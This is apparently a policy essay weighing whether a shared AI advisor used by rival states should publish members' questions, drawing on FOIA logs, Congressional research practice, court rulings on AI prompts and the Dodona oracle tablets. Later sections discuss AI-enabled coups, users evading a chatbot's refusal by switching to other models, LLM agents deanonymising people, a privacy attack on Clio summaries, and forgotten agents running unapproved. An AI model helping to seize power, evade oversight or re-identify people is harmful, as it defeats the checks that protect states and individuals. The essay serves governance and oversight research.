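The SEC has since become more cautious. Its *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* page (2015, later updated) offers one set of logs that ends in June 2017 and another that begins in May 2020. The newer set contains less information, partly because the law protects some details, and leaves out searches from the SEC's own addresses. The SEC doesn't explain that omission, but its staff's downloads could show which companies it was investigating. The operator of a shared advisor would probably want a similar exemption for its own questions, and members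 would have reason to object.

### Requests for government records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request unpublished federal records, with exceptions for matters such as national security and trade secrets. Agencies log the requests, and people can request the logs. The agency sends the records to whoever asked and doesn't always publish them, so for a while outsiders may see a question without its answer. They can get the answer by making the same request, just as a rival member could get most of the advisor's answers by asking it the same questions.

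Gargano, Rossi and Wermers (2015), in *The Freedom of Information Act and the Race Towards Information Acquisition*, obtained the log of Freedom of Information Act requests made to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. Its 176,734 entries gave the date, the subject and the name of the person or firm asking. In 529 of the requests, large investors, many of them hedge funds, asked about publicly traded companies.

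In the same quarter as the request, the fund bought shares in the company 29% of the time, sold 31% of the time and left its holding unchanged 40% of the time. Someone reading the log would have learned which company interested the fund but almost nothing about whether it would buy or sell. Still, the requests seem to have mattered to the funds. In the following quarter, the shares they had bought beat a standard benchmark by 5.26% on average, and those they had sold fell short of it by 3.09%. The same funds' trades did less well without a request.

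In late 2011 the hedge fund SAC Capital increased its stake in Charles River Laboratories, but a reader of its request to the FDA could easily have thought it was preparing to bet against the company. On 23 December an SAC employee asked for any warning letters or critical inspection forms the FDA had issued to Charles River in the past five years. Five days later the FDA sent three inspection reports, the latest from 2009, and charged $35.50. SAC's holding rose from about 70,000 shares at the end of September to 240,000 at the end of December, and in January the share price jumped 17% in a day.

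Gargano and colleagues think SAC probably bought because the FDA had sent no recent bad news, though they can't tell whether it bought before or after the reply. If they are right, the decision depended on the answer, so even a skilled reader could not have predicted it from the question alone. The same would be true of Member A's question about B's fuel, since A would impose a blockade only if it learned that B would soon run out.

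Many requesters hide their identity or what they're asking for. Of the 14 entries on a sample page of the FDA's log, five came from FOI Services, which files requests in its own name for clients who want to stay anonymous, and one came from "John Doe". Law Street Media's *How Private Detectives Use FOIA* explains that a requester can also ask for whatever an earlier requester received and cite only the reference number, which makes the entry meaningless until somebody looks up the earlier one. The 529 requests therefore come from investors who didn't mind being seen or didn't think about it, and the most sensitive requests may well be missing.

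Readers can now also search many agencies' logs at once by subscribing to FOIAengine, a commercial database that Law Street Media's founder helped create. The database held more than 230,000 requests when IRE's *New member benefit will provide free access to FOIAengine* announced free subscriptions for investigative reporters.

### Reporters who don't want to be scooped

MuckRock's *Using FOIA logs to develop news stories* explains how reporters can use these logs to find stories in other people's requests. Society of Environmental Journalists' *Interior Dept. FOIA Logs Published Online* points out that a log can show reporters what their competitors are working on, which means it can also expose their own work.

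In 2010 Mayor Richard Daley of Chicago decided to post the city's log of public records requests online, with each requester's name and organisation, the documents wanted and the date the city expected to release them. Daley presented this as transparency. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Chicago mayor to post all public records requests on website* reports that critics called it a tip service for rival reporters, and that some suspected revenge for stories about scandals in his administration. The City of Chicago's *File a Law FOIA Request* still warns people that the law department will post their names and requests. Nobody seems to have counted the requests that reporters dropped as a result.

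Journalists made a related complaint when seven federal agencies tried publishing records for everyone at the same time as they released them to the person who had asked. Jason Leopold of Vice News said he had lost an exclusive story on Guantánamo Bay this way, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journalists complaining about too much government disclosure*. But in a 2016 survey reported by the Society of Environmental Journalists, about 80% of journalists supported the idea, most of them with conditions such as a delay of between a day and a month. A short delay is enough for reporters because they usually finish a story soon after the documents arrive, but a government with a two-year plan would want a much longer one.

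Public logs also lead to arguments about why a question was asked. In 2024 ProPublica reported that three investigators for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had sent federal agencies thousands of requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). They asked for staff lists and for civil servants' messages mentioning subjects such as "climate equity" or voting. Heritage was also running Project 2025, which promoted a plan to make civil servants easier to dismiss, and ProPublica suggested that the requests might help identify whom to dismiss. A Heritage spokesman replied that the work was more about what officials were doing than who they were, according to Law Street Media's *A Blizzard of FOIA Requests from Heritage Foundation*.

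ProPublica relied heavily on what Heritage had published about its aims to interpret its requests. The requests alone could also have come from a researcher studying climate policy, although one who wanted only to understand the policy would have less use for individual officials' messages. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Heritage Foundation sends lots of FOIAs. That shouldn't be a problem* defends reporting on Heritage's purpose but warns that agencies could use a presumed purpose as an excuse to refuse requests they dislike. An advisor's operator could use the same excuse to refuse an unpopular member's questions.

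Publicity doesn't seem to have discouraged Heritage, whose investigators boasted of filing more than 50,000 requests in two years. An organization that wants officials to know it is watching them loses nothing when its questions become public.

### Questions that bidders must share

Governments buying ships or software usually let bidders ask about the contract before making an offer. Under the World Bank's standard bidding documents, the buyer sends every bidder its reply and a description of the question, without saying who asked. The buyer shares the reply so that no bidder gains an advantage from a private answer.

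Competitors can still learn from each other's questions. Suppose five shipyards are bidding to build a ferry and one asks whether the buyer would accept delivery four months late. The others will conclude that somebody is short of capacity, and in a small industry they may guess who. Bidders therefore word their questions neutrally, or make an assumption instead of asking. They can also use a question to cause trouble for a competitor, for example by asking whether the buyer will insist on a safety record that only that competitor lacks.

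Before a rewrite that began in 2025, the US Federal Acquisition Regulation required agencies to share information that bidders needed, but barred them from disclosing a reply to one company if doing so would reveal that company's "confidential business strategy".

A bidder that asks a good question helps its competitors as much as itself. Under question-only publication, the asker would at least keep the answer to itself, so members would have a stronger reason to ask than bidders do. They would also have more to lose, because a shipyard that reveals a weakness loses only one contract and can bid for another.

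### How Congress treats its own questions

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, is probably the closest existing counterpart to a shared advisor. It does research for legislators of both parties, who compete with one another and couldn't each afford a comparable staff. The same specialist may help one senator write a bill and another find its flaws.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) doesn't tell anyone outside an office what that office has asked. Its stated reason is that legislators and their staff should be able to explore, debate and revisit an idea without anybody finding out. A senator can ask what would happen if Congress cut pensions, then reject the idea without ever having to explain the question to voters. An office that receives a confidential memorandum may publish it.

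Since 2018, the law has required publication of the Congressional Research Service's general reports, but not its confidential work for particular offices. Congress has therefore chosen nearly the opposite of publishing only the questions, since the public gets many of the answers but none of the questions. Outsiders can infer from a new report that Congress is interested in a subject, but they could usually have learned that from the news.

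The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is much more open about who asked. Its reports usually begin with a letter to the legislators who requested them. If asked about unfinished work, the GAO will normally say who requested it and what it covers. Legislators can delay the release of a finished report for up to 30 days. The GAO's published protocols present these rules as a way to deal openly and consistently with every office and agency.

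The nature of the work probably explains much of the difference. The GAO has to demand records from an agency and interview its officials, so it can't keep an audit secret, and the agency will want to know who requested it. CRS can do most of its research without telling anyone.

Legislators often announce their requests to the GAO in press releases, because calling for an audit puts pressure on the target agency before the audit begins. A log of these requests is therefore good evidence of what legislators want to be seen caring about, while their private doubts would be in their questions to CRS.

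CRS is least like a shared advisor where the stakes are highest. Legislators compete in elections, and a CRS memorandum is unlikely to help one of them do anything as harmful as destroying a power grid. They have little need to know what their rivals are asking, so CRS has never had to give them the assurance about each other's questions that members of a shared advisor would want. Congress also funds CRS and sets its rules, whereas several states would have to agree on who controlled the advisor. And a legislator who distrusted CRS could get an answer nearly as good from a university or a lobbyist.

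### Are a lawyer's prompts secret?

American courts have had to decide whether questions to an AI give away the asker's thinking. Under the work-product doctrine, lawyers can generally keep their preparations for a lawsuit from the other side. The protection is strongest for "opinion work product", which covers a lawyer's impressions, opinions and legal theories. A ruling in the best-known case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, describes such material as "virtually undiscoverable" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs*, 2024).

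A group of authors sued OpenAI, accusing it of training ChatGPT on their books without permission. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarise the books, and attached the prompts and summaries to the complaint. OpenAI asked for the rest of the tests, including those that hadn't supported the authors' claims. A magistrate judge agreed, reasoning that the authors had given up any protection for their tests and that OpenAI couldn't repeat them without the exact prompts and account settings, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025).

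In August 2024 the district judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, reversed that order. She found that the prompts "contain counsel's mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate" an AI tool, according to Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026). So she protected the questions because of what they would reveal about the lawyers who wrote them. OpenAI already knew the accusations from the complaint, but it might also have learned from the unsuccessful prompts which arguments the lawyers had tried and dropped, much as someone reading an advisor's log could learn which plans a member had considered.

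The ruling is limited evidence that prompts give strategy away. The judge was deciding what kind of document a prompt is, and nobody tested how much OpenAI's lawyers could have inferred from one. OpenAI had also processed the prompts on its own machines, though it presumably didn't know which accounts the authors' lawyers had used. But the operator of an advisor with nine or ten members could easily tell which member had sent each prompt.

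Later rulings have depended on who wrote the prompts and why. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in the same district took a similar view of prompts that music publishers had used to investigate Anthropic. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff in New York let prosecutors use the exchanges that Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Heppner had written to Claude without instructions from his lawyers, and Rakoff found that, under Anthropic's privacy policy, Heppner had no good reason to expect confidentiality. That month a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT records of a plaintiff who had no lawyer.

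In April 2026, Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), an entry in the law firm's list of AI decisions, still described *Tremblay* as protecting unsuccessful tests. But all these rulings come from trial courts, so other judges don't have to follow them. They also bind only people an American court can punish, so they wouldn't reassure a member worried about another state's intelligence service.

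### The lead tablets of Dodona

At Dodona in northwestern Greece, people consulted an oracle of Zeus, and many scratched their questions on thin strips of lead. The surviving strips date mostly from the sixth to the second century BC, and an edition published in 2013 contains more than 4,000 texts, many of them fragments. Only a few include anything that looks like a reply.

Even without the answers, the questions on the tablets are very good evidence of what worried people. People asked whether to marry, how to have children, whether to go to sea or change their trade, and which god to pray to for their health. A man named Lysanias asked whether he was the father of the child a woman named Annyla was carrying.

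Governments consulted the oracle too. The people of Corcyra, now Corfu, asked which god or hero they should honour to live in harmony. The question suggests a vulnerability, since a city without quarrels would be unlikely to ask it. But Corcyra was known for its civil conflicts and scholars can date most tablets only roughly, so it is hard to say which quarrel, if any in particular, prompted the question.

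Askers often folded or rolled up the lead with the writing on the inside, which may have been for privacy. Athens took greater precautions in 352 BC, when it consulted a different oracle, at Delphi, about whether to lease out some sacred land. Officials wrote the two choices on pieces of tin, wrapped them in wool, and sealed one in a gold jar and the other in a silver jar. The envoys asked only which jar the city should follow. This was probably meant to stop anyone from rigging the answer, but it also hid the two choices from the oracle. The method depended on people believing that the oracle could tell what was in the jars, whereas a member that wanted the advisor to compare two plans would have to describe them.

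Historians can learn much less from the tablets about what people did next. Many people asked whether it would be "better" to do something, a stock phrase that doesn't show which way they were leaning. The collection may also be unrepresentative, because people reused the lead, and some may have asked aloud or taken their tablets home. The names are of limited help, since historians can seldom connect two tablets to the same person. So they usually can't see someone go from asking whether to make a voyage to asking when to sail, as a reader of the advisor's log could.

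## Would publishing only the questions work as a middle rule?

None of these institutions released its questions to warn anyone of an attack, which would be the main reason to publish the questions put to a shared advisor. Publishing only the questions looks like a compromise between publishing everything and nothing, and there is a reasonable case for it.

Suppose Member A asks how fast Member B could clear sea mines from B's harbours. If B reads the question the next day, it can stockpile fuel, bring its mine-clearing ships home or ask A what it is planning. These steps are worthwhile even if B isn't sure that A is planning a blockade, because a few extra tankers of fuel cost much less than a blockade would.

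A would know in advance that B would read the question. If A's plan depended on surprise, asking for help would give it away and make it less useful, so A might drop it. But publicity can also have the opposite effect. Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which examines efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that publicising states' violations often weakens the rules, because it shows how common violations are and makes them look more threatening to other states. If the published questions showed that six of ten members had asked about a neighbour's power grid, the other four might well decide to ask too.

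The published questions would also be some evidence that nobody was misusing the advisor. A member accused of designing a banned weapon could point to a year of its questions about hospitals and harvests. But this would be convincing only if the log were complete. Each member could check that its own questions were there, but it couldn't tell whether the operator had left out somebody else's.

Withholding the answers is the easiest part of the rule to defend, because a terrorist learns far less from a health ministry's question about a pathogen than from the answer.

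### Proposals to log how powerful people use AI

Several recent proposals start from a similar worry, that people who control a very capable AI could misuse it unnoticed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to seize power, because AI could replace the officials and soldiers whose cooperation a coup needs today. They warn that a few leaders might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the same concern about AI that companies use internally. It recommends rules on who may use the best systems and under what conditions, and "targeted transparency" about that use.

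Companies can use a system for some time before outsiders know it exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic had available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

Forethought has the most detailed proposals for governments. It would require comprehensive logs of the US government's use of AI and make them federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious behaviour to an oversight body, such as a congressional committee or something like the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance. Some of these logs may not currently exist, because government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data. Members sharing an advisor would therefore have to accept more scrutiny than many governments do now.

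None of these proposals would publish every question. They would mostly give the record to people with a duty to read it, so they support inspection better than publication. But they also suggest that publication could inform citizens about their own government. If a defence minister asked the advisor how to detain the members of a parliament, the minister's own citizens would have the most urgent need to know.

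### A rival can ask the same question

Members can ask the advisor any question a rival has published, so publishing only the questions would come close to sharing all the answers among the members.

Keeping answers from outsiders still matters, because it is less dangerous for ten governments to know how to make a pathogen than for the whole world to know. Answers that depend on attached files would also stay private, as long as the operator published the questions without the files. Repeating a published question can also help the intended victim. If A has asked about B's fuel, B can put the same question to the advisor, learn roughly what A now believes, and prepare for it.

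The members could go further and have the advisor refuse repeated questions, but this would reward whoever asked first. B could ask about all its own weaknesses on the first morning, and then nobody else could ask about them. But if A asked about them first, B couldn't get advice on its own defence. The advisor would also have to decide what counts as a repeat when somebody rewords a question or splits it into three.

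Refusing by subject would be better. The advisor could answer detailed questions about B's fuel only for B, and refuse questions about making pathogens from anyone. This is probably the best reply to the objection, but the benefit would come from the refusals, which would work just as well if the members published nothing.

### Weak members would expose the most

Only members with a good AI of their own can take sensitive questions elsewhere, so the published log would contain detailed questions from weak members about their power grids, debts and coastal defences, and rather bland ones from strong members. The strong members would also learn more from the log, because they have satellites and large staffs of analysts.

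On the other hand, a small state has few spies, so the log might give it warnings that it couldn't get in any other way. A member whose main fear is invasion by a neighbour might accept revealing a good deal about itself in return. This trade works if the neighbour has to use the advisor. If the neighbour is the large power with its own AI, the small state reveals its weaknesses and gets no warning.

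The members could give each member an allowance of confidential questions, with a larger one for those that have no AI of their own. Even a small allowance would let a government ask privately about its most serious weaknesses, but it would also let A hide its plans for a blockade, since its questions about fuel and mines would use up only two. The operator could instead delay publishing any question about the asker's own territory. A couldn't use this to hide questions about B's harbours, but the delay would have to last for years to protect something like a power grid.

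### Some questions are secrets themselves

A question can do harm even if nobody sees the answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new drug that wants to ask whether a molecule binds to its target. To ask, the company has to state the molecule's structure, which is its trade secret. Similarly, if a finance ministry's published question asked whether criminals could exploit a flaw in its payment system, it would tell criminals about the flaw.

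Arms inspectors have long had this problem. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no arrangement does both, and they find evidence of this in dealings with Iraq after the Gulf War and among the great powers between the world wars. An article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI agreements and adds that restraint may be harder to achieve there. Some arms treaties rest partly on each side accepting its vulnerability to the other, but a state that expects an AI race to end in a lasting monopoly may see no reason to accept being vulnerable.

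The obvious remedy is to replace a dangerous question with a summary, such as "the finance ministry asked about the security of its payment system". There is a small precedent from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic let three outside research groups study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without showing them any conversations. Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). The changes affected less than 5% of the categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why.

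Summaries would protect honest askers fairly well but remove much of the evidence. Readers tell a hostile question from a routine one largely by its details, such as the weight of a tank. Hostile questions are also more likely to contain something dangerous, so the operator would summarise a large share of the questions that other members most wanted to read. A planner could even add a secret to a question to keep its wording off the public log.

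### Hostile planners can leave

A government preparing an attack knows which of its questions would look bad. It can ask its own AI or human experts those questions and keep asking the shared advisor about harmless subjects such as harvests. Honest members have less reason to hide their questions, so publication could expose the members it was meant to protect.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (Axios, 2026) gives OpenAI's account that after ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead, probably with Chinese AI models running on their own machines. The user still took status reports to ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them. People who have another AI to use still make mistakes, though this user presumably didn't expect OpenAI to publish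 anything.

Officials' mistakes would give some protection. Suppose a plan requires twelve revealing questions, and each has a 2% chance of reaching the advisor because an official forgets the rules. The chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If readers recognise what the slip reveals in a quarter of those cases, they detect about 5% of such plans.

The best reply is that a planner who avoids the advisor has to use something worse. An attack planned that way might fail, or never seem promising enough to try. How much this matters depends on how far the advisor is ahead of the systems members can run privately. If their own systems were only a few months behind, a patient planner would lose very little by avoiding the advisor.

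### Does the warning justify the exposure?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these points trade off. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance that some member is preparing a hostile plan. If the members publish their questions, readers have a 30% chance of detecting the plan in time, which would avert a loss of 10,000. The expected benefit of publishing is 0.01 × 0.30 × 10,000 = 30 per year.

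Members also ask 1,000 honest questions that year. Each has a 1% chance of exposing something a rival can use, in which case the asker loses 5. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × 5 = 50, so the members are worse off by 20. They would break even only if readers detected 50% of hostile plans.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers detect 30% of plans | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Readers detect 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
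| Planners evade, and readers detect 5% | 5 | 50 | −45 |
| Planners evade, but weaker advice halves the damage they do | 52.5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Planners evade, but a plan would cause a loss of 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Evasion alone reduces the benefit to 5 and leaves the cost unchanged. In the fourth row, the members gain 5 from the plans they detect and another 47.5 because the undetected ones do half as much harm. So publication might be worthwhile even if it caught almost nobody, as long as it drove hostile planners to a much worse source of advice.

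The last row shows how much the result depends on the size of the disaster. Anyone who thinks the advisor could help a member win a major war will put the loss far above 10,000, which makes even a small chance of detection valuable. But exposing an honest member's weaknesses would probably do more harm too, because a rival could use them in that war.

Exposure could even make an attack more likely, since a rival that learns about B's fuel shortage may consider a blockade. Without publication, the expected loss from hostile plans is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If publication let readers stop 30% of plans but also raised the chance of one from 1% to 1.5%, the expected loss would be 0.015 × 0.70 × 10,000 = 105. Publication would then do more harm than good, even without counting the harm from publishing the thousand honest questions.

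The calculation also leaves out false alarms and the questions that members stop asking, which both count against publishing. If readers wrongly suspected somebody ten times a year, with a loss of 2 each time, the total loss would be 70.

The totals also don't show how the gains and losses are divided among members. Suppose ten members ask 100 honest questions each and share the benefit equally. In the case with 30% detection, each gains 3 from the warnings and loses 5 from exposure. If one large member moves its sensitive questions to its own AI and cuts its loss from exposure to 1, it has a net gain of 2, while the other nine still have a net loss of 2 each. Under the Forethought plan for an international project, the United States could impose the rule by itself and would also be one of the members best able to avoid the losses.

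### How the four rules compare

| What the members publish | Warning of hostile plans | Check on misuse | Protection of weak members | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Good, if planners still ask | Good: readers see both the request and the help | Poor, though they get everyone's answers | Poor |
| Nothing | None | None without an inspector | Good, if the log is secure | Good: nobody has a reason to leave |
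| Answers only | Some, because readers can guess many questions | Partial: readers see the help but not who got it | Fair | Fair |
| Questions only | Some | Partial: readers see the request but not the help | Poor | Poor |

In this table, question-only publication falls between publishing everything and publishing nothing just for warning and misuse. It exposes weak members about as much as publishing everything does, and gives planners almost as much reason to leave. Its advantage over full publication is that it keeps dangerous answers from the public, but the members could get most of that benefit by publishing everything except those answers.

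The rule looks best where members have no good alternative to the advisor, few of them have weaknesses unknown to the others, and the worst thing a member could ask for would be catastrophic. Close allies might meet the second condition, but they would have the least need for warnings about one another. Rival states need the warnings most, but publishing their questions would also do them the most harm.

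### Leaving out the names

The operator could publish the questions without saying who asked them. B would still learn that somebody was interested in its harbours, and a member that asked a foolish question might avoid embarrassment.

AI has made this kind of anonymity much weaker. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their real names. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave AI agents a summary of each person's posts and had the agents search the web. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt in these experiments cost between $1 and $4.

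Lermen and colleagues note that these profiles were much easier to identify than most, partly because people who link an account to their real name aren't trying to hide. A harder test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had released after removing some personal details. The agents appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and also named 2 people who didn't fit the transcripts.

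Working out who asked a question in the advisor's log would be far easier than identifying someone on the internet, because there are only ten members to choose from. If the advisor rewrote each question in a standard style, that would hide a ministry's habits of phrasing but not its interest in one particular river.

Suppose readers could identify the asker as often as they did on Hacker News, and that publishing a question did no harm when they couldn't. The harm in the calculation above would fall from 50 to about 33, which is still more than the benefit of 30. The benefit would also fall, because a planner who might stay anonymous has less to fear, and B might respond to the wrong member.

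Publishing the questions without names could work for a group with many members and similar interests, such as several hundred hospitals or city governments. A question about a failing water pump could have come from any of them, and the others would benefit from knowing that somebody had the problem. This rule would suit members that want to learn about common difficulties or see what kinds of misuse people attempt. It would be little help to a small group of states that want to know which of them is planning an attack.

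### Publishing only topic counts

The members could also publish the number of questions on each topic and keep the wording private. Anthropic's pilot did roughly this with about 250,000 conversations. Its tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), had Claude answer a researcher's question about each conversation and then grouped the answers. The researchers saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

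They learned useful things, for example that over half of the conversations in one study involved handing consequential work to AI. But Anthropic found that a badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The process was also slow and expensive. According to Anthropic's appendix on the pilot, staff reviewed every category by hand, and the studies left out data from business customers, who probably resemble the members of a shared advisor more than private users do.

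According to Anthropic's description of Clio, a topic must reach a minimum number of users or conversations before anyone sees it, because a rare topic might identify someone. A plan for a blockade might involve only a dozen questions, so a rule that protects individuals this way would tend to hide the plan too.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a system that offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. An AI picks out keywords from each conversation and counts them. The software adds random noise to each count and keeps a keyword only if its noisy count is above a threshold. A language model then proposes topics based on the remaining keywords. Two numbers, ε and δ, set the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy. With one keyword per question, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold is 15.

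| Questions that contain the keyword | Chance that the keyword survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 7 million |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 27% |
| 20 | 99.5% |

With these settings, the keyword "sea mines" would almost certainly be dropped if A asked ten questions about them, but would almost certainly survive if A asked twenty, because the guarantee covers single questions and not everything that one member asks. The operator could protect everything a member asks by counting each member only once per keyword, but with ten members, even a subject that all of them had raised would survive just 0.2% of the time. When no keywords survive, the language model suggests topics from its general knowledge, so the members could publish a sensible-looking list that had nothing to do with their questions.

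Systems without such a guarantee show more but can leak private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. An outsider who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could learn that person's medical history from the published summaries in up to 65% of cases, and was almost never wrong. An outside audit of Anthropic's pilot had not identified any users. Annamalai and colleagues think the audit gave too little weight to people who can both use the chatbot and see the summaries, and everyone sharing an advisor would be in that position.

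Topic counts would be most useful to an organisation with hundreds of members that wanted to show the public what it used the advisor for, or to see whether interest in a subject such as drought was rising. They could reveal shared priorities without exposing many weaknesses, but they would be almost useless as a warning system.

### Letting only an inspector read the questions

Under the last variant, the public and the other members see nothing, and an inspector reads the log to check for specific kinds of misuse. This is closest to what the logging proposals recommend. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that outside auditors should examine AI companies, with deep and secure access to non-public information.

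International bodies already handle secrets in this way. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to report another state's nuclear violations but fear revealing how they found out. A suitably equipped international organisation can analyse the intelligence and act on it without spreading it widely. Their book draft, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to commercially sensitive economic information. States that would give such a body their secrets might also let it read their questions.

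Unlike a rival government, an inspector can ask the member for an explanation before anyone else becomes alarmed. If A says it asked about sea mines for a naval exercise, the inspector can ask to see the exercise plan. Honest members are also less exposed. Suppose the chance that a question harms its asker falls from 1% to 0.1%, with the remaining risk coming from leaks and from inspectors who pass information to their home governments. The harm in the earlier calculation then falls from 50 to 5, and detecting 5% of hostile plans would be enough to offset it.

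The benefit depends on whether the inspector tells B about the mines question. Telling B reveals A's business, perhaps wrongly, but keeping quiet leaves B without a warning. The members would have to agree in advance on what justifies telling B. They would find this much easier for a banned weapon, which no member is supposed to be working on, than for a blockade plan that might be routine contingency work.

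Members that don't trust any inspector might want their questions checked without anyone reading them. A cryptographic tool called a zero-knowledge proof can convince somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Chiesa and colleagues proved that it can't work for every claim that depends on an outside source, such as a laboratory test. In the drug example, a dishonest company could invent good results for a molecule. To catch it, the partner would have to ask the laboratory to test that molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

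They also found a way round this. If the laboratory digitally signs every result, the company can prove that it holds a genuine result for a molecule with the right properties, without showing the molecule to anyone but the laboratory. Similarly, the advisor could judge each question against an agreed list of banned subjects and sign its judgement. A member could then prove to the inspector that the advisor had judged all its questions acceptable. The operator would still see the questions, as it already does, and would have to sign the total number so that a member couldn't leave any out.

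Such a proof would be only as good as the list of banned questions and the advisor's judgement. An advisor that can recognise banned questions can also refuse to answer them, so the proof would mainly reassure the other members that it was refusing. It wouldn't help with harder cases, where an inspector would want to read the question and ask what it was for.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests instead recording who acted on an AI system's output when a decision was made, who could have overruled them and what happened. An inspector could then see what members did with the advice rather than guess from their questions. This would avoid most of the confusion over contingency plans, but the record would come too late to warn anybody.

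It would also help with questions that no person decided to ask. *Who Can Say No?* points out that an AI agent stores its instructions but not their purpose, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. In a survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though the paper treats the survey as rough. If one of A's forgotten agents asked about B's harbours every Monday, A might honestly be unable to tell the inspector why.

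Inspection would suit a small group of rival states that mainly want to know whether anyone is using the advisor for something they have all agreed to ban. They would need an inspector they could all tolerate, with access to the complete log and a procedure for acting on what it found. Someone planning a banned activity could still evade inspection by using another AI, but honest members would have much less reason to leave than if their rivals could read everything they asked.
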